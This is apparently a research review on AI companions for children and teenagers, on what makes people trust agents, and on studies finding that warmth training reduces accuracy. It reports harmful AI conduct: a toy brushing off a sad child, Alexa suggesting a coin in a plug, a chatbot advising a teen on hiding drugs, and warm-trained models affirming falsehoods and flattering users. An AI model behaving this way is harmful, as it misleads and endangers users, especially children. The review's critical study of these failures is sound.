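Younger children often encounter conversational agents as voices in smart speakers or soft toys. In 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published an early study of how generative AI toys might affect children up to age five. They filmed 14 children in London playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, then interviewed each child and a parent.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes an AI toy that responded poorly to children's feelings. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad", it misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", then asked what to talk about next. A five-year-old who said "I love you" was reminded to make sure that "interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". That reply looks like a safety rule written for adults. Limits on affection may be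 sensible, but a five-year-old can't understand this one and may feel rejected.

Pretend play also went wrong. When one child offered the toy an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Even so, children hugged it, kissed it and said they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said this may just reflect vivid imaginations. She worries that a child may tell the toy about a feeling instead of telling an adult, and then get comfort from neither.

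In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) saw similar failures when eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Gabbo and two other Curio toys. The children treated the toys as new acquaintances, asking about birthdays and favourite colours. One girl was disappointed that a toy had no phone number.

Then the conversations broke down. The toys would stop only if a child said "go to sleep", so "go to bed" had no effect. Children repeated themselves, spoke louder, tried politeness, shook the toys and hit them on the head. One boy told a toy it was under arrest and later complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

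The toys in these scenes caused plenty of friction, which complicates the idea that AI removes it from children's lives. In the research on babies, either side can repair a misunderstanding by adjusting to the other, but here the children did nearly all the adjusting. That may teach persistence, but it doesn't teach what it is like when someone realises they have misunderstood you.

Older voice assistants had the same weakness. Earlier studies summarised by Dangol and colleagues found that children rephrase requests, repeat them and raise their voices when an assistant doesn't understand. At home, parents often step in to help, and parent and child end up talking about the problem. Parents have fewer chances to do this when the child is using a toy in a bedroom. Two boys in the study said that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, interrupted less and answered faster than the toy, so the problem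 may be the toy's timing more than the idea of a talking toy.

These two studies included only 22 children in total, so they can show what kinds of problems occur but not how often. Both used toys from one company, and neither measured development. *If My Toy Could Talk*, published in October 2026, still describes research on children's interactions with generative AI toys as limited. Better speech recognition would fix some of the failures, but a toy that recognized every word and responded kindly to every feeling would raise the opposite concern, that it was too easy to confide in.

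### The "empathy gap"

In 2024, Nomisha Kurian used the term "empathy gap" for the problem of chatbots that speak fluently but respond poorly to children's emotions and unusual ways of talking. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*, this matters more for children because they are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human, and often more willing to confide in it. A friendly manner can therefore lead children to trust a chatbot more than its understanding justifies.

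Kurian based the argument on real incidents. In 2021, Alexa told a 10-year-old to touch a live electrical plug with a coin. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, gave researchers posing as a 13-year-old tips on hiding alcohol and drugs. Both companies added safeguards afterwards.

The dangerous answers in both cases had little to do with empathy, since a blunt agent could also have given them and a very affectionate one could have refused. Kurian's idea is more useful as a warning that a child will not notice when an agent is facing a situation it can't handle. The cases can't show how common such failures are, and they involved much weaker systems than today's. Kurian responded with 28 questions for developers, schools and families, including whether a chatbot can interpret children's speech and whether it directs children to a responsible adult.

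### What teenagers say about AI companions

Teenagers' own accounts support both predictions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, published in September 2026, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. One person wrote that practising romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

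In other posts, one user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another said that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, so real people now had more trouble meeting their expectations. The second account resembles the "maladaptive relational learning" that Ha and colleagues predict, though one person's account can't show that the chatbot caused the change.

Rehearsing relationships with an agent can also teach the wrong lesson. Some users described characters that continued unwanted advances after a clear request to stop. An adolescent who is learning how relationships work needs to see refusals respected. An agent's value for practice therefore depends on how it responds when the user sets a limit, as well as on how patient it is.

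Posts about comfort and support (1,553) were almost as numerous as posts about guilt, lost time and other harms of dependence (1,730), and one post could count towards both. These counts don't measure how common either experience is among teenagers, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse and told the AI model that extracted quotations to prioritise dependence and distress. The number of posts about comfort is striking given that focus.

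The posters' ages are also uncertain because nobody confirmed them. A language model classified each post by whether it was likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17, using clues such as mentions of teachers and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled teen-relevant were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts.

Most ordinary users in schools seem to react much less intensely. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 students at five Belgian secondary schools in 2023, soon after Snapchat added My AI to its app. About 70% had sent it a message. They rated how often they felt various emotions afterwards on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), averaging 2.04 for positive feelings such as enthusiasm and 1.58 for negative ones such as distress.

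Younger students were more likely to have tried My AI and reported more positive feelings, which fell by an average of 0.13 points with each year of age. They may have seen it as more human, but younger adolescents also tend to report more positive feelings in general. The survey asked about a 2023 chatbot that many students had perhaps tried only once or twice, so it provides little evidence about the effects of talking to a modern companion every night for a year.

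### Evidence of benefits

The clearest benefits come from agents designed for a specific task. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, review research in which structured, predictable sessions with robots helped autistic children to engage socially. They conclude that AI is more likely to support development when sessions are short and have a goal, an adult helps to direct them, and children carry the skills over to their interactions with people. Much of their evidence comes from older children, so they apply it to under-fives by analogy.

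*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among higher-education students at several institutions. The students used it about three and a half days a week, more than the trial required, and it improved their emotional well-being, mainly by supporting positive feelings such as calm. The trial did not include children. The therapeutic chatbots in the previous section also reduced depression in groups that included adolescents, but the trials didn't measure whether the adolescents got better at handling emotions on their own.

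An agent may also reach teenagers who would otherwise get no help. Ha and colleagues mention those who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQ+, or have little access to counselling. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Some of them might have talked to a parent if the chatbot hadn't existed, in which case it displaced that conversation. Others would have kept quiet, and for them a chatbot that suggests talking to a trustworthy adult could be a first step towards help. The 63% figure doesn't show how many belong to each group.

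Early-years staff consulted in *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* thought that AI toys might benefit children's language, although they worried about privacy and safeguarding. Their hope is reasonable, since a toy can keep a conversation going when no adult is free, but neither of the toy studies above measured whether children's language improved.

None of these possible benefits clearly requires an agent to claim that it cares. A robot can teach turn-taking, and a chatbot can help someone prepare for a difficult conversation, without hiding that they are machines. A relational manner might still bring in teenagers who would ignore a plainer agent. Kim and colleagues' results make that plausible, but the study measured what adolescents liked to read, not what they would use or benefit from.

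### How could a study show a developmental effect?

Very little research follows young people over time. Vanhoffelen and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted stronger motives to use AI for company or escape, which in turn predicted dependence on it. This suggests some of the link between AI use and distress arises because distress leads adolescents to use AI. The year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues was not a study of child development, and about a quarter of those who returned for the second round had stopped using chatbots.

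Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study, which will include data from their phones. The study could show whether someone contacts a partner less in weeks when they use AI more. But it covers digital technology in general, and the adolescents will choose their own level of use, so it will face the same problem as other studies that don't assign use at random.

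To show that an agent's style affects development, researchers would need to assign styles at random. They could recruit adolescents who already use a general assistant and give each one of three versions for two or three years. The first would be relational, and the second would be warm but open about having no feelings. The third would be like the second but would also encourage users to discuss problems with the people involved. All three would need the same safeguards and quality of advice. It would be wrong to assign 12-year-olds to an agent that says it loves them, but researchers could compare styles that companies already offer to that age group.

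The main outcome should be a skill, because liking a chatbot or feeling calm after using it is not emotional development. Once a year, each participant could discuss a real disagreement with a friend for ten min. Observers who don't know which version the participant uses would rate whether the two listened, compromised and made up. Teachers could report how the participant handles frustration, and the participant could record how long quarrels last. If an always-patient agent takes away practice that users need, those with the relational version should fall behind on these measures, especially if they also spend less time with friends. They should keep pace or move ahead if the agent lets them rehearse these skills, and those who were shy at the start may benefit most.

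Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 16 ÷ d² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in loneliness when adults gave up AI for two weeks, would require about 1,600 adolescents per group at the end of the trial. If only 37% stayed, as in the Character.AI survey, each group would have to start with more than 4,300.

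A study of younger children could start with their parents, as the trial of emotion coaching did. Some families would use a talking toy together, pausing to discuss what it had said and how the child felt. Others would let the child play with it alone, and a third group would get an ordinary soft toy. If children who used the talking toy alone later named fewer emotions than those with the soft toy, and children who used it with a parent named more, it would suggest that the talking toy's effect depends on whether an adult joins in.

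## What makes people trust an agent?

People trust an agent mainly when it seems competent. A warm or human-like manner adds less, and in the largest experiment it made no difference to overall trust. Most of these cues affect how people rate an agent more clearly than how they use its answers. The main exception is when an agent expresses uncertainty, since phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" helped people avoid wrong answers.

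### Competence and warmth

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked 115 people in Los Angeles, mostly young adults, to talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. About half of them talked to nine versions that combined minimal, medium or maximal warmth with minimal, medium or maximal competence. They sent each version two messages, then rated it on seven-point scales.

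Trust was 2.3 points higher at maximal than at minimal competence, but only 0.6 points higher at maximal than at minimal warmth. Warmth added 1.3 points to human-likeness, while competence had no clear effect on it.

Competence looks so dominant partly because the range tested included deliberately incompetent agents, which few companies would release. Most of the gain in trust came from raising competence from minimal to medium. Raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.34 points, less than the 0.54 points from making a cold agent moderately warm. Among fairly capable agents, then, a cold manner might reduce trust about as much as a modest loss of ability.

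The other participants met agents that varied in two kinds of empathy. They trusted agents about half a point more when the agents recognised what the user was feeling. When agents seemed to share the feeling, participants found them more human but not measurably more trustworthy. This is encouraging for the transparent style, since an agent can show that it understands a feeling without claiming to have one.

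### Human-like wording and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested a much smaller change. They showed 2,165 US adults the same 20 answers about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and some participants also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud.

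Neither the pronoun nor the voice affected how trustworthy people found the system overall. The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, so some of it may be chance. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing human-like agents, says that first-person pronouns and emotional language increase credibility and lower perceived risk, but in these results the pronoun's effect depended on the topic.

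The voice made answers seem more accurate on average, although the words were identical. It also made the system seem more human, but by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25.

People who saw the system as more human-like tended to trust it more. However, the voice made the system seem more human without raising overall trust, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that making an agent more human makes people trust it. The link may exist because people who like a system rate it highly on everything.

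Human-like descriptions of a product have similarly small effects. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), people compared systems described in human-like or plain terms. When asked about personal trust, they favoured the human-like description 56.5% of the time if it presented the system as thinking, but about 47% of the time if it used biological metaphors or suggested that the system acts on its own.

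### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which got only four of the eight right. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The software chose at random which answers to hedge, and the rest of each answer stayed the same.

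| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

People gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time when it didn't hedge and 74.8% of the time when it hedged in the first person. Their overall accuracy was about nine points higher with first-person hedges than without hedges, almost matching that of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

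First-person hedges barely changed participants' beliefs about whether the system was able, honest and well-meaning, which scored 3.90 out of 5 without hedges and 3.86 with them. A trust questionnaire covering only these beliefs would have missed most of the hedges' effect. Participants' willingness to use the system fell more, from 3.25 to 2.91. A company that judged its wording by how much people wanted to use the product would therefore have a reason to remove the hedges, even though they made people more accurate.

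Because the hedges were random, they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have made people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw no hedges.

General caution helps when an agent is wrong half the time, but if an agent is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers. The impersonal hedge already had this effect, reducing the share of correct answers people accepted from 94.8% to 83.1%. Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, but research that Kim, Liao and colleagues cite found that the doubt models expressed at the time was a poor guide to their accuracy.

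People rely more on an agent's answer when it is worded confidently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore easily be noise, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that.

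In a student experiment at Aalborg University by Argot and others, 24 people found a chatbot more competent when it answered trivia questions with certainty. A model can put "I am certain" in front of a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so expressing certainty is an easy way for an agent to gain trust it doesn't deserve.

### Eight personalities asking for money

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested whether an agent's personality affects people's decisions as well as their ratings. They had 360 people in the UK and the EU talk for three minutes to a version of GPT-4o that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each of the eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and rational or emotional reasoning. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

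Pessimism had the clearest effects. It lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37, and left people in a noticeably worse mood. Rational arguments raised perceived competence by 0.36 points but did not affect trust.

Donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to pessimistic agents than to optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given money to relieve the bad mood the agent caused, and they coin the term "affective dark patterns" for this kind of influence. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a borderline result with imaginary money is weak support for a new category of manipulation.

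The experiment is more useful as a warning about correlations. Participants who trusted the agent one point more gave €0.97 more, and those who found it one point more competent gave €0.92 more. If trust and competence drove donations, pessimism should have reduced them by about €0.55:

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

If donations changed at all, they rose instead. People who already cared about wildlife may have both liked the agent more and given more. A company can't assume that a design that raises trust will change behaviour as much as such a correlation implies.

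The submissive versions also come closest here to testing apology, because they were instructed to speak "apologetically and hesitantly". They seemed slightly more benevolent than the authoritative versions (by 0.21 points, p = 0.05) but no more trustworthy. However, people often didn't notice the submissive manner. In a separate check with 193 people, only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive agent recognised it as submissive.

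Apologising while asking for a donation is very different from apologising for a mistake, which is when an apology should matter most. *Humanizing Machines* cites research in which human-like cues raised people's expectations and made them angrier when the system failed. An apology from a human-like agent may therefore have more damage to repair, but to test this, an experiment would have to make the agent fail before it apologises.

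### Letting users set the personality

If people differ in what they trust, designers could let them choose an agent's traits. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as decency, engagement, vibrancy and subservience. Each person discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project with the chatbot. They set all the sliders at the start and could then move one slider after each reply.

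Participants' trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 beforehand and 3.85 afterwards, a gain of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40). The researchers conclude that using the system increased trust, but the first score measured trust in automated systems in general, while the second measured trust in a chatbot that participants had just used for three pleasant, low-risk conversations. Nobody used the same chatbot with a fixed personality, so the sliders may have contributed nothing. A better test would pair each participant with someone who gets the same sequence of settings but can't control them.

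For each of the three topics, most people chose a helpful agent. They tended to want more depth and engagement for the nightmare and a plainer, steadier agent for the team project. Some preferred a "more rough and honest" agent because it sounded more like a friend. A single warm default would therefore suit some tasks and people better than others.

### Why results may not carry over to other countries

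Nearly all the participants so far lived in the United States or Europe. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants talked with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food.

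The researchers varied two sets of features. The first was presentation, such as a human name, emoji, informal language and uneven response times. The second was sociability, including warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Each participant interacted with an agent that had one of the four combinations.

Afterwards, participants played a game for real money. They started with 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to give back. Someone who trusts the AI to share should send more.

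Across all six countries, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human than the least human-like one on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But they sent both versions almost exactly the same number of points. With about 600 people per version, the experiment could rule out an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either.

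One likely reason is that the human-like chatbot did not seem more competent or intelligent, and competence mattered most to the participants in Los Angeles. Another is that each person met only one version, whereas Kadambi and colleagues' participants met nine, and the adolescents who trusted the relational chatbot more had read two conversations side by side. Warmth stands out when people can compare versions, but users of a real product usually know only one.

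The game is a limited measure of trust. Participants knew the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so they were judging whether a self-interested player would share. That is closer to trust in the AI's integrity than in its competence, and it doesn't measure whether they would follow the chatbot's advice about a rash.

The average also conceals possible differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased self-reported trust and made people more willing to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but little sociability reduced both. The same product decision could therefore succeed in one market and fail in another, for several reasons:

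- **People start from different places.** In an earlier study by the same team, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated the same chatbot as more human-like (3.98 out of 5) than people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States did (3.29). Some of this gap may come from how people in different countries use rating scales.
- **The same words mean different things.** According to *Humanizing Machines*, "maybe" sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans, so even the hedges that made Americans more careful might be read differently elsewhere.
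- **Expectations differ.** Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems fake. They did not test this.

The results for individual countries are much less certain than the overall ones. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers also made 108 comparisons (six countries, three versions and six outcomes), of which about five would look significant by chance alone. The design's effect on how human the chatbot seemed was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the paper's summary reports the effect in every country. It is too early to design a special chatbot for Japan on this evidence, or to assume that an American result applies there.

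### When is trust deserved?

Suppose two agents each answer 200 questions. Agent A is right 90% of the time and agent B 70%. Users can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they follow 85% of both kinds from each agent.

| Out of 200 answers | Agent A (90% right) | Agent B (70% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users follow | 153 | 119 |
| Wrong answers that users follow (relying too much) | 17 | 51 |
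| Right answers that users reject (relying too little) | 27 | 21 |
| Wrong answers that users reject | 3 | 9 |

A gives 180 right answers, but its users follow only 170 of its answers, so overall they rely on it too little. However well they spot errors, they reject at least 10 right answers. B's users also follow 170 answers, but only 140 of B's answers are right, so they rely on it too much and follow at least 30 wrong ones. Calibrated users would follow A more often than B.

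Suppose that a friendlier manner raises trust, and people follow 95% of the answers from both agents. Whether this helps depends on what they would have done otherwise. Say they look up any answer they reject, and get it right 80% of the time. Each group now follows 20 answers it would previously have looked up, and looking them up would have given 16 correct answers. A is right on 18 of the 20 and B on 14, so A's users gain two correct decisions and B's users lose two, although a survey would show the same rise in trust for both agents.

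Kim, Liao and colleagues counted how often people accepted a wrong answer, and in their experiment people made better decisions with the wording that left them less willing to use the system. Neither Kadambi and colleagues nor Schimmelpfennig and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers. Flattery can also raise trust, and a warmer model may make more mistakes, in which case people would trust it more even though it was less reliable.

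## Are warm agents less accurate?

Training a chatbot to sound warm can make it less accurate, especially when the user is sad or already believes something false. The main evidence is an Oxford Internet Institute study of five models. Critics replied in October 2026 that retraining can damage a model whatever tone it is trained to use. They are partly right, so it is uncertain how much of the loss of accuracy comes from warmth itself.

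### Five models learn to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) selected 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The conversations contained 3,667 chatbot replies, with an even mix of factual, creative, technical and other requests. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound warmer, with more empathy, more informal language and words like "we", and told it to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged.

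The researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the rest could have changed in meaning. Rewrites that soften corrections would teach a model to do the same, which affects the content of its replies as well as their tone.

The researchers trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The models' warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each model after two passes with its original version. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

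Each pair of models answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common falsehoods, 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 500 medical questions. The researchers took the medical questions from exams and reworded them as everyday queries, for example about a brother or a daughter. They also tested versions of the questions with an added remark, such as an expression of sadness, a wrong belief or both. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of its grades.

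In the paper's example, a user mentions feeling down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model's reply expresses sympathy, then adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" Medical errors are more worrying than this one, which will harm few people. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title (2026), describes a warm model's answer to whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but the warm one called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

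### How many more mistakes did they make?

The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A question alone, average | 7.43 |
| A medical question | 8.6 |
| A question about a common falsehood | 8.4 |
| A conspiracy or disinformation prompt | 5.4 |
| A trivia question | 4.9 |
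| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| A question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| A question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |

Error rates in this study rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and the average relative increase was 60.3%. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17%, for example, the increase is 7 percentage points, but the model makes 70% more mistakes. The relative increase was largest on tests where the original models made few mistakes, such as the one on disinformation.

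The paper's summary gives a different figure, "+10 to +30 percentage points". The University of Oxford's press announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, applies that range to tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims, but the average increases in error rate on those two tests were 8.6 and 5.4 points, and the average was below 10 on all four tests. The range probably describes the worse combinations of model, test and added remark. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, the losses in accuracy stayed below 10 points when averaged across the tests. The figure of 7.43 points better summarizes how warmth training affected answers to ordinary questions.

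The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user was sad, but sadness added only about 4.5 of those points, and the rest of the gap was there without it. Happiness and anger added nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), described the gap as nearly doubling with sadness because it used a baseline of 6.8 points. The *Nature* version uses 7.43 and puts the increase at 60%. The researchers wrote only a handful of emotional remarks, so other ways of expressing sadness might have a larger or smaller effect.

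The same subtraction applies to wrong beliefs. About 7 of the 11 extra points would have been there anyway, which leaves roughly 4 to attribute to a greater tendency to agree with the user. The researchers also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a wrong belief. This is consistent with the 11-point increase if the original models went wrong on about 28% of such questions and the warm ones on about 39%.

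### Was warmth the cause?

Retraining can change a model in ways that nobody intended, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested four other explanations.

Training the models to be warm does not seem to have made them worse in general. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

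Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and a short answer has less room for a correction. But adjusting for length reduced the average loss in accuracy only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the opposite tone. The warm models had been trained on replies rewritten by GPT-4o, so the researchers had the original replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these cold versions. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. This suggests that the warm tone caused the warm models' extra errors, rather than the conversations themselves.

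Finally, the researchers instructed the models to be warm instead of training them to be. Accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a wrong belief, but these losses were generally smaller and less consistent than after training.

### The reply: retraining does damage too

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added a control that no earlier study had included, which was to train the models on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. The researchers rebuilt the collection with 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617 and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies, the second made every reply warm, and the third adapted the tone to the request. They then trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training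 adjusts).

The table compares the first two versions. Each figure is the change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama: tone unchanged | Llama: warm | Qwen3: tone unchanged | Qwen3: warm | DeepSeek-R1: tone unchanged | DeepSeek-R1: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical exam | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
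| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

Across the three factual tests, models trained on replies with the tone unchanged lost an average of 6.3 points, and those trained on warm replies lost 5.9. So in this experiment, warmth did no additional damage on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to "distribution shift", a mismatch between the training data and the later task. The training conversations were long and varied, while the tests mostly asked single factual or reasoning questions.

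They then tried training data that matched the tests, using 4,803 examples from sources covering mathematics, medicine, safety, emotional support and similar subjects. With this data, even uniformly warm training lowered scores on the same three factual tests by an average of only 0.6 points. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 23 points in mathematics disappeared.

Three limitations weaken this second result. Several of the sources were practice sections of the tests later used to evaluate the models, so the training may have taught exam skills that hid any harm from warmth. The matched data also contained less than a third as many examples, and less training usually does less damage. This time there was no version with an unchanged tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of training on matched data.

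### What survives the reply

Uniformly warm training still made the models less honest under pressure. The test first asks a model a plain question and treats the answer as the model's belief. It then applies pressure, for example by requesting a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the reply contradicts that answer.

With the matched data, Llama's honesty score fell by 0.23, from 0.50 to 0.27, when all the training replies were warm, and by 0.08 when their tone was adapted to the task. The other two models also did worse with warm replies than with adapted ones. Qwen3's score fell by 0.09 with warm replies and rose by 0.20 with adapted ones, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 0.13 with warm replies and 0.06 with adapted ones.

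The test has only 125 items, so a difference of up to about 0.12 between two scores could easily be due to chance. Llama's fall of 0.23 is clearly larger than that, but its fall of 0.08 is not. The score is also erratic: Qwen3's unexpectedly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.63, after training on the ordinary conversations with no change of tone. The honesty result is a reason for concern about uniform warmth, but I wouldn't base a product decision on it alone.

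### Adapting the tone to the task

In the adapted version, Shi and colleagues matched the tone of each reply to the type of request. Replies about mathematics, logic and law were direct, and medical and safety replies were professional. Replies to users who were wrong or seeking agreement were firm. Only emotional support replies, about 17% of the examples, were warm.

Adapted training did better than uniform warmth on honesty but slightly worse on the medical exam in all three models. It also changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. A firm reply to a mistaken user probably contains a correction, while a warm one may not, so some of the gain in honesty could come from teaching the models to correct people.

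Another difficulty is confining a trained manner to one subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be sycophantic about a single subject, such as law. The models then flattered users about finance, security and sport almost as often as about the subject they were trained on. Limiting the training to a model's later layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice, but not of sycophancy. Warmth may not spread in the same way, and the training included no examples of plain speaking in other subjects. Still, a company that trains an agent to be tender with grieving users should check whether its answers on unrelated subjects, such as tax, have changed.

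### Which control is more convincing?

The two controls answer different questions. Suppose that training on these conversations costs *t* points of accuracy in any tone, that warmth costs another *w*, and that a direct, concise style gains *c*. The results in *Nature* then amount to:

warm training: *t* + *w* ≈ 7

cold training: *t* − *c* ≈ 0

Subtracting one from the other gives *w* + *c* ≈ 7. The cold control therefore shows that warm training is worse for accuracy than cold training, but not how much of the difference arises because warmth harms accuracy and how much because directness improves it. Directness may well explain some of it, because Llama-70b became slightly more accurate after cold training. Training with the tone unchanged would measure *t* directly, and Shi and colleagues are right that the original study needed it. But they don't discuss the cold control, which is the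 best evidence against their explanation.

Their measurement of *t* doesn't transfer easily to the original study. Their models processed about five times as many conversations in total, at twice the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. This heavier training could cause damage that the original training did not. Their models were also all small, and the one clear loss of general knowledge in the *Nature* study occurred in its smallest model.

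The studies differ even more in how they tested the models. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, which gives a warm model room to hedge or go along with a false claim. The reply by Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for medicine and common falsehoods, and required an exact match for trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on multiple-choice questions, so tests of this kind might miss the problem. The reply's sycophancy test covered opinions on politics, philosophy and research, not facts. Llama agreed with the user more than 96% of the time before it was trained to be warm, so warmth had almost no room to increase its sycophancy.

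Experiments without training are useful because they set *t* to zero. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama the warm instructions from the original study, its score fell from 74% to 58% on common falsehoods and from 55% to 43% on the medical exam. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, lost only one or two points on each. The plain instructions used for comparison told the model to focus on accuracy, which may explain part of Llama's loss. The warm instructions also raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because their detail helped it to organise its reasoning. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a steering vector made Llama more sycophantic without retraining it, which is consistent with Llama's losses on the first two tests.

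The evidence suggests that warmth reduces accuracy in models like these, probably by less than the 7.43 points in the original study. Repeating that study with one more version of the training data, in which the tone stays the same, would give a much better estimate.

### Do current models have the same problem?

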